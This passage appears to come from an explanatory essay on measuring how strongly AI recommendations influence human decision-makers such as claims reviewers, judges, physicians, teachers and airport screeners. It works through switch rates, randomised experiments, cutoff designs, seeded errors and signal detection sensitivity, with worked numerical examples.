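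Suppose a reviewer judges 200 claims. On 40 of them her first judgment is wrong and the AI is right, and on 20 her first judgment is right and the AI is wrong. She switches to the AI's answer on 30 of the 40, a correct-switch rate of 75%, and keeps her own answer on eight of the 20, a correct-retention rate of 40%. If she changes no other answers, she switches on 42 of the 200 claims, a switch fraction of 21%.

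Neither rate means much without the other. A reviewer who always adopts the AI's answer scores 100% on correct switches and 0% on correct retention, and one who never changes her mind scores the reverse. If a reviewer switches without regard to whether the AI is right, her two rates should add up to about 100%. For example, switching on a random 70% of disagreements would give average rates of 70% and 30%. A higher total suggests that she can tell good advice from bad. Our reviewer's total of 115% is only weak evidence of this, because random switching at the same frequency would have produced an average of 28 correct switches and six correct retentions, just two fewer of each. She corrected 30 errors and introduced 12, which is slightly worse than if she had always followthe AI, correcting 40 and introducing 20.

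Casolin and colleagues explain that these rates require a first judgment because a person may accept a wrong recommendation when she had already made the same mistake herself. Earlier studies often counted every accepted error as overreliance. By that measure, a reviewer in the insurance example who never saw a recommendation would have an overreliance rate of 20%, because she would make 20 of the system's 100 errors on her own.

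Measuring the two rates separately also helps when an organisation changes what the screen shows. Schemmer's group found that people who saw which features of a case had influenced the AI made more correct switches, but did not keep correct answers significantly more or less often. In an experiment with 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues found no benefit from explanations of this kind. Explanations that showed similar examples seemed to make the AI easier to understand, but people who saw them accepted more of its wrong recommendations.

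Both rates leave out the claims on which the reviewer and the AI agreed from the start, but an insurer can use those claims to check for ordinary second thoughts. A reviewer who changes her answer after the AI has agreed with her isn't following its recommendation. If she does this on 5% of such claims, at least some of her switches towards the AI on other claims probably also came from looking at the file again. Her true rate of second thoughts may be higher than 5%, since the AI's agreement should discourage them.

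### Updating or deferring?

A reviewer can switch to the AI's answer without deferring to it, because the recommendation is evidence about the claim. Suppose she thinks a claim is valid and the AI recommends refusing it. Her judgments are right 80% of the time, which gives odds of 4 to 1 that the claim is valid. The AI's record gives odds of 9 to 1 that it isn't. If their errors are unrelated, the combined odds are 4 to 9, or a 31% chance that the claim is valid, so she should switch. If something in the file had made her 95% sure, the combined odds would be 19 to 9, or a 68% chance that the claim is valid, and she should keep her answer.

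Someone who updates rationally will therefore switch mostly when she was unsure, whereas someone who simply defers will switch about as often whether she was sure or not. The insurer can look for this pattern if it records her confidence along with her first judgment. It should first check that her confident judgments are right more often than her doubtful ones, because the programmers who missed defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were mostly confident too. Even then, the insurer would learn how she weighs the AI's answer against her own, but not whether she read the file carefully before making her first judgment.

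### Relying too much, or on the wrong claims

A reviewer can lose accuracy by following the AI too often or too rarely, and also by following it on the wrong claims. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two losses in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person's final decision matches the AI's recommendation, given that her first judgment differed from it. They then compare her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better one.

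In the insurance example, the reviewer's first judgment differs from the system's recommendation on 260 claims. The system is right on 180 of these and she is right on 80. Suppose 100 of the 260 claims contain handwritten notes that the system reads badly, and she is right on 70 of those and the system on 30. On the other 160, she is right on 10 and the system on 150. The ideal decision-maker would side with her on the handwritten claims and with the system on the rest, for 220 correct decisions. Adding the 720 claims on which both were right from the start gives a benchmark of 940. The baseline is the number of correct decisions she could reach by always following whichever of the two is more accurate overall. Here that is the system, with 900. Combining the two perfectly could therefore add 40 correct decisions.

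Suppose the actual reviewer keeps her own answer on 50 of the 260 claims, is right on 30 of those, and follows the system on the other 210. She gets 910 claims right, 30 below the benchmark. To divide this shortfall, Guo and colleagues ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do if she also had to follow the system on 210 claims. The ideal decision-maker would keep the reviewer's answer on 50 handwritten files and get 920 claims right.

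| | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always following the system (baseline) | 900 |
| The actual reviewer | 910 |
| Ideal choices at the actual reviewer's reliance level | 920 |
| Ideal choices at the best reliance level (benchmark) | 940 |

The gap between 940 and 920 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often. The gap between 920 and 910 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong claims. Guo and colleagues divide each gap by the 40 decisions the reviewer could have gained, giving losses of 0.5 and 0.25. Encouraging her to trust herself more often might reduce the reliance loss, but she would need to learn about the handwritten notes to reduce the discrimination loss.

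A reviewer can have the ideal reliance level and still do badly. The ideal decision-maker follows the system on 160 of the 260 disputed claims. A reviewer who also followed it on 160, but chose them at random, would get only about 862 claims right, fewer than if she had always followed the system.

Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's group had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than they should have, but this only slightly reduced their performance. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

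The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker can know. In the main calculations, she learns from the same results she is tested on, so she can seem to predict things that nobody could have predicted from the question. This raises the benchmark and probably overstates the loss. Guo and colleagues treat the benchmark as an upper limit and report that a more cautious calculation supports their conclusions.

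The method also shows when an experiment can't reveal much about a person's contribution. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a much more accurate AI. Even the ideal decision-maker barely improved on always following the AI. Similarly, if nothing in the claim files helped the reviewer identify the system's errors, the insurer's benchmark would equal its baseline, and both losses would be undefined because the possible gain would be zero.

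### Asking for a first judgment changes the review

All these measures depend on a first judgment, but asking for one may change how the reviewer decides. She may study the file more carefully because she has to commit to an answer, or defend that answer because it is on record. She may also take less care because she knows she can revise it. A reviewer who entered "pay" on every claim and then copied the AI's recommendation would be wrong at first on half the claims, but would get a perfect correct-switch rate because copying the AI would correct her careless answers.

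These effects are hard to avoid at the same time. The pathology experts had two weeks between their judgments, which probably weakened any commitment to the first one but gave them time to change their minds for unrelated reasons. Showing the recommendation immediately would leave less time for such changes, but the experts would probably be more committed to their first judgment.

Some researchers recommend having people judge first as a "cognitive forcing" technique, which makes them think before they can accept an answer. It reduced overreliance in the experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, but the benefit is less clear in one by Fogliato and colleagues, where people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction with the defendant's profile, while others had to make their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy.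 When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, people who judged first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. So judging first may bring people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them recognise bad advice.

A trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI was more discouraging (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026). Neely (2026) summarises the results in *A human in the loop is not a control*. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

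The physicians didn't always copy the AI, or their accuracy would have fallen to zero along with the AI's. A group that copied the AI on about a quarter of the sounds, and was right on 78% of the rest, would show roughly the same drop. This assumes that only the AI's reliability changed, but in the last block the researchers also mismatched what the physicians heard and saw, which may have made the sounds harder to classify even without the AI.

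One group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer, but this didn't improve their performance. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Stubbornness alone can't explain this, because the AI was always wrong in that block and a physician who stuck to a correct first judgment would have been right every time. Either many of the first judgments were wrong, perhaps because of the mismatched cues, or the physicians abandoned correct ones. Correct-retention rates would help to show whether the physicians needed better evidence for their first judgments or needed to rely less on the AI.

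This was one small laboratory trial of a single skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and AI systems rarely fail so completely. The trial doesn't show that judging first generally makes people worse, but it gives insurers a reason not to assume that requiring a first judgment will protect them when the system fails.

If the insurer mainly wants to measure its reviewers, it could ask for a first judgment on a random tenth of claims and compare the final decisions on those claims with the final decisions on the rest. If reviewers agreed with the system on 85% of the sampled claims and 97% of the others, asking for a first judgment evidently changed their decisions, so the movement measured in the sample wouldn't describe their ordinary work. Measuring the system's influence on the other claims requires a design that doesn't ask for a first judgment.

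### Text and code

These measures are harder to apply when the AI writes a letter or a program. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly correct, or can concern questions with no agreed right answer. A reviewer may sensibly accept one paragraph and reject the next, so recording only whether she switched to the AI's answer or kept her own doesn't describe her decision.

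One solution is to divide the work into parts that can be right or wrong. The claims reviewer could list her own reasons for refusing a claim before she sees the AI's draft of the refusal letter. The insurer could then check whether she adopted the AI's correct reasons, and whether she dropped any of her own correct ones because the draft left them out. It could use these results to calculate both of Schemmer's rates, although its auditors would have to agree on what counts as one reason. The rates can't cover the letter's tone if there is no correct tone.

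For matters of taste, the insurer could still measure how far the reviewer moves. The modified weight that Rosbach and colleagues used requires only the distances from the final answer to her first answer and to the advice. Instead of differences between numbers, the insurer could use the share of words that differ between the final letter and her own draft, and between the final letter and the AI's draft. But a reviewer who polished the AI's prose would seem to have used her own judgment a lot, while changing "we will pay" to "we will not pay" would barely affect the measure.

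A programmer who wrote a full version of the code first would defeat the purpose of using an agent, but she could record how the finished program should behave. In the billing task that Dissanayake and colleagues used, she might write that a charge followed by an equal refund should leave a total of zero. If the agent's code gave a different total, she could correct the code or decide that her expectation was wrong. Changing a correct expectation to fit faulty code would be like a pathologist abandoning a correct estimate. Her record would cover only the requirements she thought of, and writing it might lead her to test for refunds when she otherwise wouldn't have.

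## How can influence be measured when no first judgment was recorded?

An insurer can randomly choose what a reviewer's screen shows for each of many claims. Nobody can observe what she would have decided about a single claim if the screen had shown something else, but randomising makes the groups of claims alike on average. If her decisions then differ between the groups by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from what she saw. The insurer could also randomise reviewers instead of claims, but reviewers differ in skill and strictness, so it would need many of them for those differences to average out.

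### Hiding the recommendation on some cases

Suppose the insurer hides the system's recommendation on a random half of the claims but keeps a record of it. The reviewer agrees with the recommendation on 74% of the claims where she can't see it and 97% of those where she can, so showing it raises agreement by 23 percentage points. Because the insurer measures the 74% directly, it doesn't have to assume that her errors and the system's are unrelated. If another reviewer agreed with the system on 82% of the hidden claims because she tended to make the same errors, the insurer wouldn't mistake that agreement for copying.

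A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial of this kind. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew them in advance, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group.

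On average, the printout had little effect on how severe the judge's decisions were. But *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) also compared each decision with the recommendation, even when the judge never saw it. The percentages below come from the paper's counts for 1,891 first arrests.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
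| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |
| Judge required cash bail where the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge required cash bail where the PSA recommended a signed promise | 15% | 11% |

The judge became harsher where the PSA recommended cash bail and more lenient where it didn't. These changes nearly cancelled out, so looking only at the overall share of cash bail would have missed the effect of the recommendations. Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect is probably between about 2 and 10 points. The judge would have agreed with about 70% of the recommendations without seeing them, so showing them removed roughly a fifth of the disagreement.

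Ben-Michael and colleagues also wanted to know whether the decisions got better. As in the earlier bail study, some outcomes are missing because the judge didn't release everyone on a promise, but randomisation gets around the problem. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each would stay out of trouble if released on a promise. If the judge releases 600 such people in one group and 620 in the other, the second group must contain 20 fewer people who faced cash bail unnecessarily. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate, and they found no significant difference. So the printout influenced the judge's decisions without detectably improving them. (Following the PSA every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed.)

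These were interim data, and the 5.6 points may not all be due to the recommendation. The printout also listed the person's age and criminal history, so the judge may have responded to those facts rather than to the recommendation. An insurer could avoid this ambiguity by making the files with and without a recommendation identical except for the word "pay" or "refuse".

The comparison also assumes that seeing a recommendation on one case doesn't affect decisions on others. Imai and colleagues left out repeat arrests to make this more plausible, and they report evidence consistent with it. But a judge who has read hundreds of recommendations may learn to predict the next one, which would raise agreement on cases where the recommendation is hidden and make the effect look too small. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a broader version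 of this problem, in which the design of an experiment biases the decision maker. A claims reviewer who judges half her claims unaided may also stay in practice and rely on the system less than she would if it advised her on every claim.

The modest effect in Dane County is fairly typical of courts. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on AI in judicial decisions and concludes that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

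An experiment can withhold other information as well as the AI's recommendation. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether professional radiologists had an AI's predictions and whether they had contextual information that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists used the predictions, but gave them too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information. If a radiologist and an AI both predict disease because of the same shadow on an X-ray, the AI's prediction adds little, and a radiologist who counts it as separate evidence will be too confident. The earlier calculation that multiplied the reviewer's odds by the system's would go wrong in the same way if the reviewer's and the system's errors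 were related.

### Showing a different recommendation on the same case

Hiding the recommendation measures the effect of showing one. To measure the effect of its content, the insurer has to vary what the system recommends. Suppose the insurer has two versions of the system, each right on 90% of claims, which disagree on 100 claims in 1,000. For each claim, it shows the reviewer the recommendation of one version, chosen at random. If, among the 100 claims on which the versions disagree, she pays 45 of the 50 when shown "pay" and 10 of the 50 when shown "refuse", the causal effect of the recommendation on those claims is 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7.

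Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, did this with 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. They trained one model on a single year of past admissions and another on two years. Each model predicted every applicant's chance of admission as a score from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and didn't know which model had produced it.

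Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is too small to distinguish from chance. The effect also didn't grow consistently with the gap between the two scores, as it should have if officers were anchoring on the score they saw.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the score officers saw had little effect on their decisions. I would make a slightly weaker claim. Their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point, but officers admitted only about 4% of these applicants when they saw the lower score, so a one-point increase would improve such an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

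An ordinary log of these decisions would have been misleading. Applicants with higher displayed scores were much more likely to get in, but this would also happen if no officer ever looked at a score, because the models give strong applicants higher scores and the officers favour those applicants too. Lee and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that the scores were meaningful inputs to the decisions. The randomised comparison is better evidence, and it suggests that the particular score displayed mattered little.

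It doesn't show why. Officers may have given the scores little weight, or used them but sensibly ignored small differences. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not as a recommendation to admit or reject anyone. So an insurer whose screen displays "refuse" shouldn't assume its reviewers would be as little influenced.

### Changing only the name of the source

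A reviewer may respond to the source of the advice as well as its content. To test this, researchers can give all reviewers the same recommendation but tell some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to reassess a student exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. The mark was always wrong by three points. In one version of the exercise, the student had answered four of five questions correctly and deserved 8, and in the other, the student had answered only one correctly and deserved 2. The teachers could see which answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark.

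| Existing mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance from fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from fair mark, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers deferred to the AI, correcting the harsh mark less when they believed an AI had given it than when they believed a colleague had. After adjustment for differences between teachers, their final marks were 0.30 points further from the fair mark under the AI label, a difference equal to 22% of the average distance under the colleague label.

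Suppose instead that the AI label had made teachers raise the harsh mark further. Their marks would have been fairer, but the label would still have influenced them, because the student's work was identical. A teacher who reacted this way would also tend to overturn an AI's correct marks. The results for the lenient mark lean slightly in this direction, since teachers ended closer to the fair mark under the AI label. But the interval includes both no effect and as much deference as with the harsh mark.

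Goulas and colleagues attribute the deference mainly to a belief that the AI was competent. I doubt this, because teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions, and they gave these ratings only after marking the work.

It can also be reasonable to treat two sources differently if one is more accurate, and the teachers had no information about either source's track record. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) avoids this problem in a survey experiment with 372 Danish physicians. It keeps the accuracy of a diagnostic signal constant and varies only whether the signal appears as an AI prediction or a familiar urine test. The physicians make decisions before and after seeing the signal, so the researchers can also measure how much each physician's decision changes.

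An experiment that changes only the label saying who made a recommendation can't measure the influence of the recommendation itself, because a person who copied every recommendation would give the same answer under every label. In the experiment with teachers, all of them saw a suggested mark of 5, and even those who thought it came from a colleague gave final marks well below the fair one on average.

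### Using a cutoff

The insurer may already have useful data if its software turns a score into a label. Suppose the system gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100 and displays "high risk" at 70 or above. A claim that scores 69 is hardly different from one that scores 70, but the reviewer sees a warning only on the second. If refusals jump at 70, the warning probably caused the jump. Statisticians call this comparison of cases just above and just below a cutoff a regression discontinuity design.

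Say reviewers refuse 30%, 31% and 32% of claims scoring 67, 68 and 69, and 45%, 46% and 47% of claims scoring 70, 71 and 72. On each side of the cutoff, refusals rise by one percentage point for each point of the score, so without the warning we would expect 33% at a score of 70. The actual rate is 45%, so the warning adds 12 points. Comparing the average rates on the two sides, 31% and 46%, would overstate the effect as 15 points, because claims above the cutoff are also slightly more suspicious.

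This works only if nothing else changes at 70. If the insurer also sends high-risk claims to a stricter team, the jump combines the effects of the label and the team. It also fails if people can move a case across the cutoff, as Spanish police officers could with a borderline indicator, because the cases just above it would differ from those just below.

The score also has to vary finely enough that near-identical cases fall on both sides of the threshold. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) describes criminal-risk algorithms that recommend jail or release depending on whether a score passes a threshold, and points out that a score from a simple decision tree may take only three values. Defendants on either side of the threshold could then differ greatly.

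A subtler problem arises when software recalculates the score. Hospitals use early-warning scores to alert staff that a patient may be deteriorating. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) discusses studies that classify each patient by the highest score during the stay. This identifies who triggered an alert, but treatment prompted by the alert may keep the score from rising further, so the highest score partly reflects the alert's effect. Patients just above and just below the threshold may then no longer be comparable. An insurer that rescores claims as new documents arrive has the same problem, and should probably record the score when the reviewer first sees the label.

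*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a score usually informs a decision without dictating it, and that the person deciding may know things the data don't record. This seriously complicates estimating how a refusal affects claimants. It is less of a problem for measuring influence on reviewers, because there we want to measure the jump in their decisions at the cutoff. A reviewer's private knowledge won't distort that measurement unless it also changes abruptly at the cutoff.

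A bail reform in Kentucky used risk scores to set a recommended default for judges. Alex Albright, whose study Lee and colleagues summarise, found that judges were more likely to override the default in favour of harsher conditions when the defendant was Black than when a comparable defendant was white. This is evidence about who benefited from the recommendation, but it doesn't measure the size of any jump the label caused. It is still a good reason to calculate any jump separately for different groups, since an average could hide that judges follow a lenient label for some defendants and disregard it for others.

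### Can these designs score one reviewer?

These designs usually produce an average for a group, because one person makes too few decisions. Goulas and colleagues collected a single mark from each teacher, so they can't say which teachers deferred to the AI. The Dane County trial had 1,891 cases and a standard error of 2.0 points, which gave it about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 5.6 points. A court would need more than three and a half years to detect an effect of that size in one judge who hears 10 such cases a week.

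Extreme copying is much easier to detect. If a reviewer agreed with the recommendation on 74 of 100 claims where the insurer hid it and on 97 of 100 where the insurer showed it, the margin of error on the 23-point difference would be about nine points. That is small enough to establish that the system strongly influences her.

Ranking reviewers takes far more data. Suppose one reviewer's agreement rises by 23 points when she sees the recommendation and a colleague's rises by 18. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the insurer would need about 3,000 claims from each, with the recommendation hidden on half. A reviewer who handles 1,000 claims a week would need three weeks, but a specialist who handles 20 would need almost three years.

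Cutoffs are worse for this purpose because only claims near the cutoff can be used. In the fraud-score example, with 100 claims at each of the six scores, the 12-point jump would have a margin of error of about 16 points. With 1,000 claims at each score, the margin would fall to about five points, but few reviewers will ever see 6,000 claims so close to one cutoff.

An insurer can reduce the noise by moving the estimate for each reviewer part of the way towards the group average, which is standard practice when there is little data on each individual. But this makes unusual reviewers look more ordinary than they are, and they may be the ones the insurer is trying to find.

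Influence can also change during the years it takes to measure. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of a study by Stevenson and Doleac, judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but used the scores less over time. An estimate of influence that pools several years of a judge's cases might not describe how she decides now.

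### Should live cases be part of an experiment?

Hiding good advice can harm people. The reviewer who copies the system on 88% of claims is right on 89% of claims when she sees its recommendations and 80% when she doesn't. Hiding 1,500 recommendations to measure her more precisely would cause about 135 more wrong decisions. Withholding advice is easier to justify when nobody knows whether it helps, as in Dane County, where the advice turned out not to detectably improve accuracy.

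The insurer could prevent much of the harm by having a senior assessor decide the hidden claims on which the reviewer and the system disagree, as in the earlier scheme for first judgments. The measurement would still use the reviewer's own decisions. The insurer would have to keep her from learning which claims the assessor changed, because that could reveal what the system had recommended.

Showing advice that the insurer knows to be wrong is harder to defend. Lee and colleagues consider it unethical to deliberately show admissions officers a less favourable score, so they used two similarly accurate models to ensure that no applicant received a score from a model known to be worse. The second model had done slightly better in testing, but it relied on older data and might not have kept that advantage. An ethics board approved the study, and no applicant was admitted or rejected automatically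 on the basis of a score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the design still had a real consequence for applicants who happened to get the lower of their two scores.

Simulation avoids these problems. The insurer can give reviewers closed claims whose correct answers it knows, and can hide, reverse or relabel the recommendations without affecting any claimant. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells. Some had help from an AI that was systematically wrong about one type of image, which would be irresponsible to try on live medical samples. Those with help made more errors on that type than people without help, but almost none on the other images, so the task was easy and the wrong advice caused the errors.

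A simulation can also combine several designs. The registered trial *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* randomly assigns schoolteachers to see no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or the same grade with context and a short rationale. It also varies whether the AI's grade is accurate on some of the exercises, so it can separate the effect of having advice from the effect of having wrong advice.

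However, people may behave differently when nothing is at stake. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* points out that participants in laboratory studies of risk scores are often non-experts acting as professionals. An insurer can use its own reviewers, but they will know that no claimant is waiting for the money, and they may read a practice file more carefully than a real one late in a busy day. The simulation could therefore understate the AI's influence on ordinary work. The insurer could check this by hiding the recommendation on a small random share of live claims, with the senior assessor as a safeguard, and comparing the recommendation's effect on live claims with its effect in the simulation.

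## Do reviewers catch the AI's errors, including planted ones?

An insurer that controls what its reviewers see can also plant wrong recommendations, called seeded errors. The share of these that a reviewer rejects is her catch rate. The insurer knows the right answer on these claims before the reviewer opens them, whereas it has to find the system's own mistakes by auditing.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend this method for people who oversee AI agents. They call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that an organisation give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. A break causes little disruption, but a reviewer with an 80% catch rate normally misses one planted error in five, so a single miss is a poor reason to retrain her. The ICO's *Human review* guidance lists a related option, "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading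 information to check that their input is meaningful.

### Planting an error

The insurer first needs realistic errors. It can sort the system's mistakes found in past audits by type (misread dates, forged invoices, outdated policies) and plant each type about as often as it occurs. The choice of errors has a large effect on the score, as Dissanayake and colleagues found with the silent defects they gave to programmers.

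It also has to be sure of the right answers, or it might penalise a reviewer for a correct judgment. It could take closed claims, have two senior assessors judge each one independently, and drop any they disagree on.

The insurer then changes the names and dates, attaches a wrong recommendation with the kind of reason the system would normally give, and puts the claim in the ordinary queue. It should prepare some closed claims with correct recommendations in the same way. If every recycled claim had a wrong recommendation, a reviewer who learned to spot recycled claims could reject those recommendations without reading the claims.

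The software must be ready to intercept the result of a planted error before the reviewer decides, so that no payment or refusal letter goes out. A dangerous command planted in a coding agent's output must be unable to run.

Rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as a catch, and rejecting a correct one counts as a false override. The insurer should also ask why the reviewer rejected a planted error, because someone who rejects 20% of all recommendations at random will "catch" 20% of the planted errors without noticing anything wrong.

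### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have used planted errors for many years. Screeners look for bombs, guns and knives in X-ray images of baggage, and threat image projection software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray of a threat into the image of a passenger's bag. According to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), the screener sees a different message depending on whether she finds a projected threat, misses one, or raises an alarm when the software has projected nothing. In the last case, the bag may contain a real threat.

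Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether screeners who find more projected threats also find more real ones. They analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people it had recruited tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of the 1,184 covert tests analysed. Screeners whose record on projected threats was one standard deviation better had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

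This is good evidence that planted threats measure something real, but the relationship is modest. The difficulty of the covert test mattered much more, with the odds of success in the hardest tests about an eighth of those in the easiest. Each screener's record contained more than 1,000 projected threats on average, from the half-years before and after the covert test, so the study doesn't show that a score based on 20 seeds predicts anything, or that earlier scores predict later performance. Buser and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

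A more basic difference between screening bags and reviewing claims is that the X-ray machines in this study had no automated explosive detection, so no system told screeners that a bag was safe. The results reflect screeners' skill and vigilance in searching, but don't show how readily they would reject a machine's recommendation.

An insurer could run its own covert tests by having someone submit invented claims through the ordinary channels. Whenever the AI got one wrong, the error would be genuine, and the insurer would already know the right answer.

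### Why catching errors isn't enough

A reviewer who rejects every recommendation catches every error but, in the insurance example, gets 90% of claims wrong. Similarly, airports that score screeners only by the share of projected threats they find would give a perfect score to a screener who rejected every bag. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate false alarm rates because the software recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners had rejected many of those for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids.

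*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns of a similar incentive in European law. The EU's AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, and the paper argues that providers may respond by designing systems that encourage overcorrection. Overseers might then discount sound recommendations, and the organisation would lose some of the benefit of using AI.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones from her general willingness to reject. Suppose every recommendation causes her some degree of doubt, and wrong ones cause more on average. She rejects a recommendation when her doubt passes a threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between her average doubt about wrong recommendations and her average doubt about correct ones, in standard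 deviations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.842 for 80%, −0.842 for 20% and −1.645 for 5%. The reviewer who works alone rejects 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 180 of the 900 correct ones, so her catch rate is 80%, her false override rate is 20%, and her d′ is about 1.68. A colleague who has the same catch rate but rejects only 5% of correct recommendations has a d′ of about 2.49.

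The threshold has its own measure, the criterion:

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

A positive value means that she is reluctant to reject, and a negative value means that she rejects readily.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False override rate | d′ | Criterion | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| Has the same sensitivity but rejects only on strong doubt | 32% | 1.6% | 1.68 | 1.31 | 92% |
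| Catches 80% with few false overrides | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 | 93.5% |
| Copies on 88% of claims, judges the rest | 9% | 2% | 0.67 | 1.66 | 89% |
| Rejects a random 99% | 99% | 99% | 0 | −2.33 | 11% |

The reviewer in the second row tells good recommendations from bad no better than the one who works alone. She catches far fewer errors but makes more correct decisions, because nine recommendations in ten are right and she seldom overrides one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to people who take advice from an AI, and finds that a general tendency to accept improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. A target of catching 80% of errors would make this reviewer's decisions worse, unless missing an error did much more harm than overriding a correct recommendation.

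Her advantage depends on the theory's assumption that doubt comes in degrees, modeled here as two bell curves of equal width. If a reviewer could only be sure or unsure, she couldn't pick out her best-founded doubts, and raising her threshold wouldn't help.

An organisation that looks only at accuracy or agreement can also miss a change in how much evidence people require before deciding. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the design of an AI tool may cause this change even if people perform equally well.

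A skilled reviewer can still have a low d′. The reviewer who copies the system on 88% of claims judges the rest as well as the reviewer who works alone, but her d′ is only 0.67 because she judges so few herself. The insurer could find out whether the problem is skill or copying by giving her some claims without recommendations. If she did well on those, it should look at her workload before paying for training.

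The formula also fails when a reviewer makes no false overrides, because z has no finite value at 0%. In a laboratory version of cancer screening, Chen and Howe (2016), *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, handle this by adding half an error. The careful reviewer described earlier rejected 30 recommendations and was right every time. If we count half a false override among the 900 correct recommendations, her d′ is about 2.7. If the sample contained only 90 correct recommendations, and she again caught 30% of the errors and made no false overrides, it would be about 2.0. An organisation should therefore publish the two rates and the number of cases along with d′.

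### How many seeds does a score need?

A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 seeded errors has a catch rate of 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 92%, so ranking reviewers on 20 seeded errors each would mostly reflect luck. If she catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%.

A score's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Buser and colleagues found that a screener had to see between 93 and 189 projected threats, depending on the half-year, for the score to reach a reliability of 0.7, and between 357 and 728 for 0.9. They consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining.

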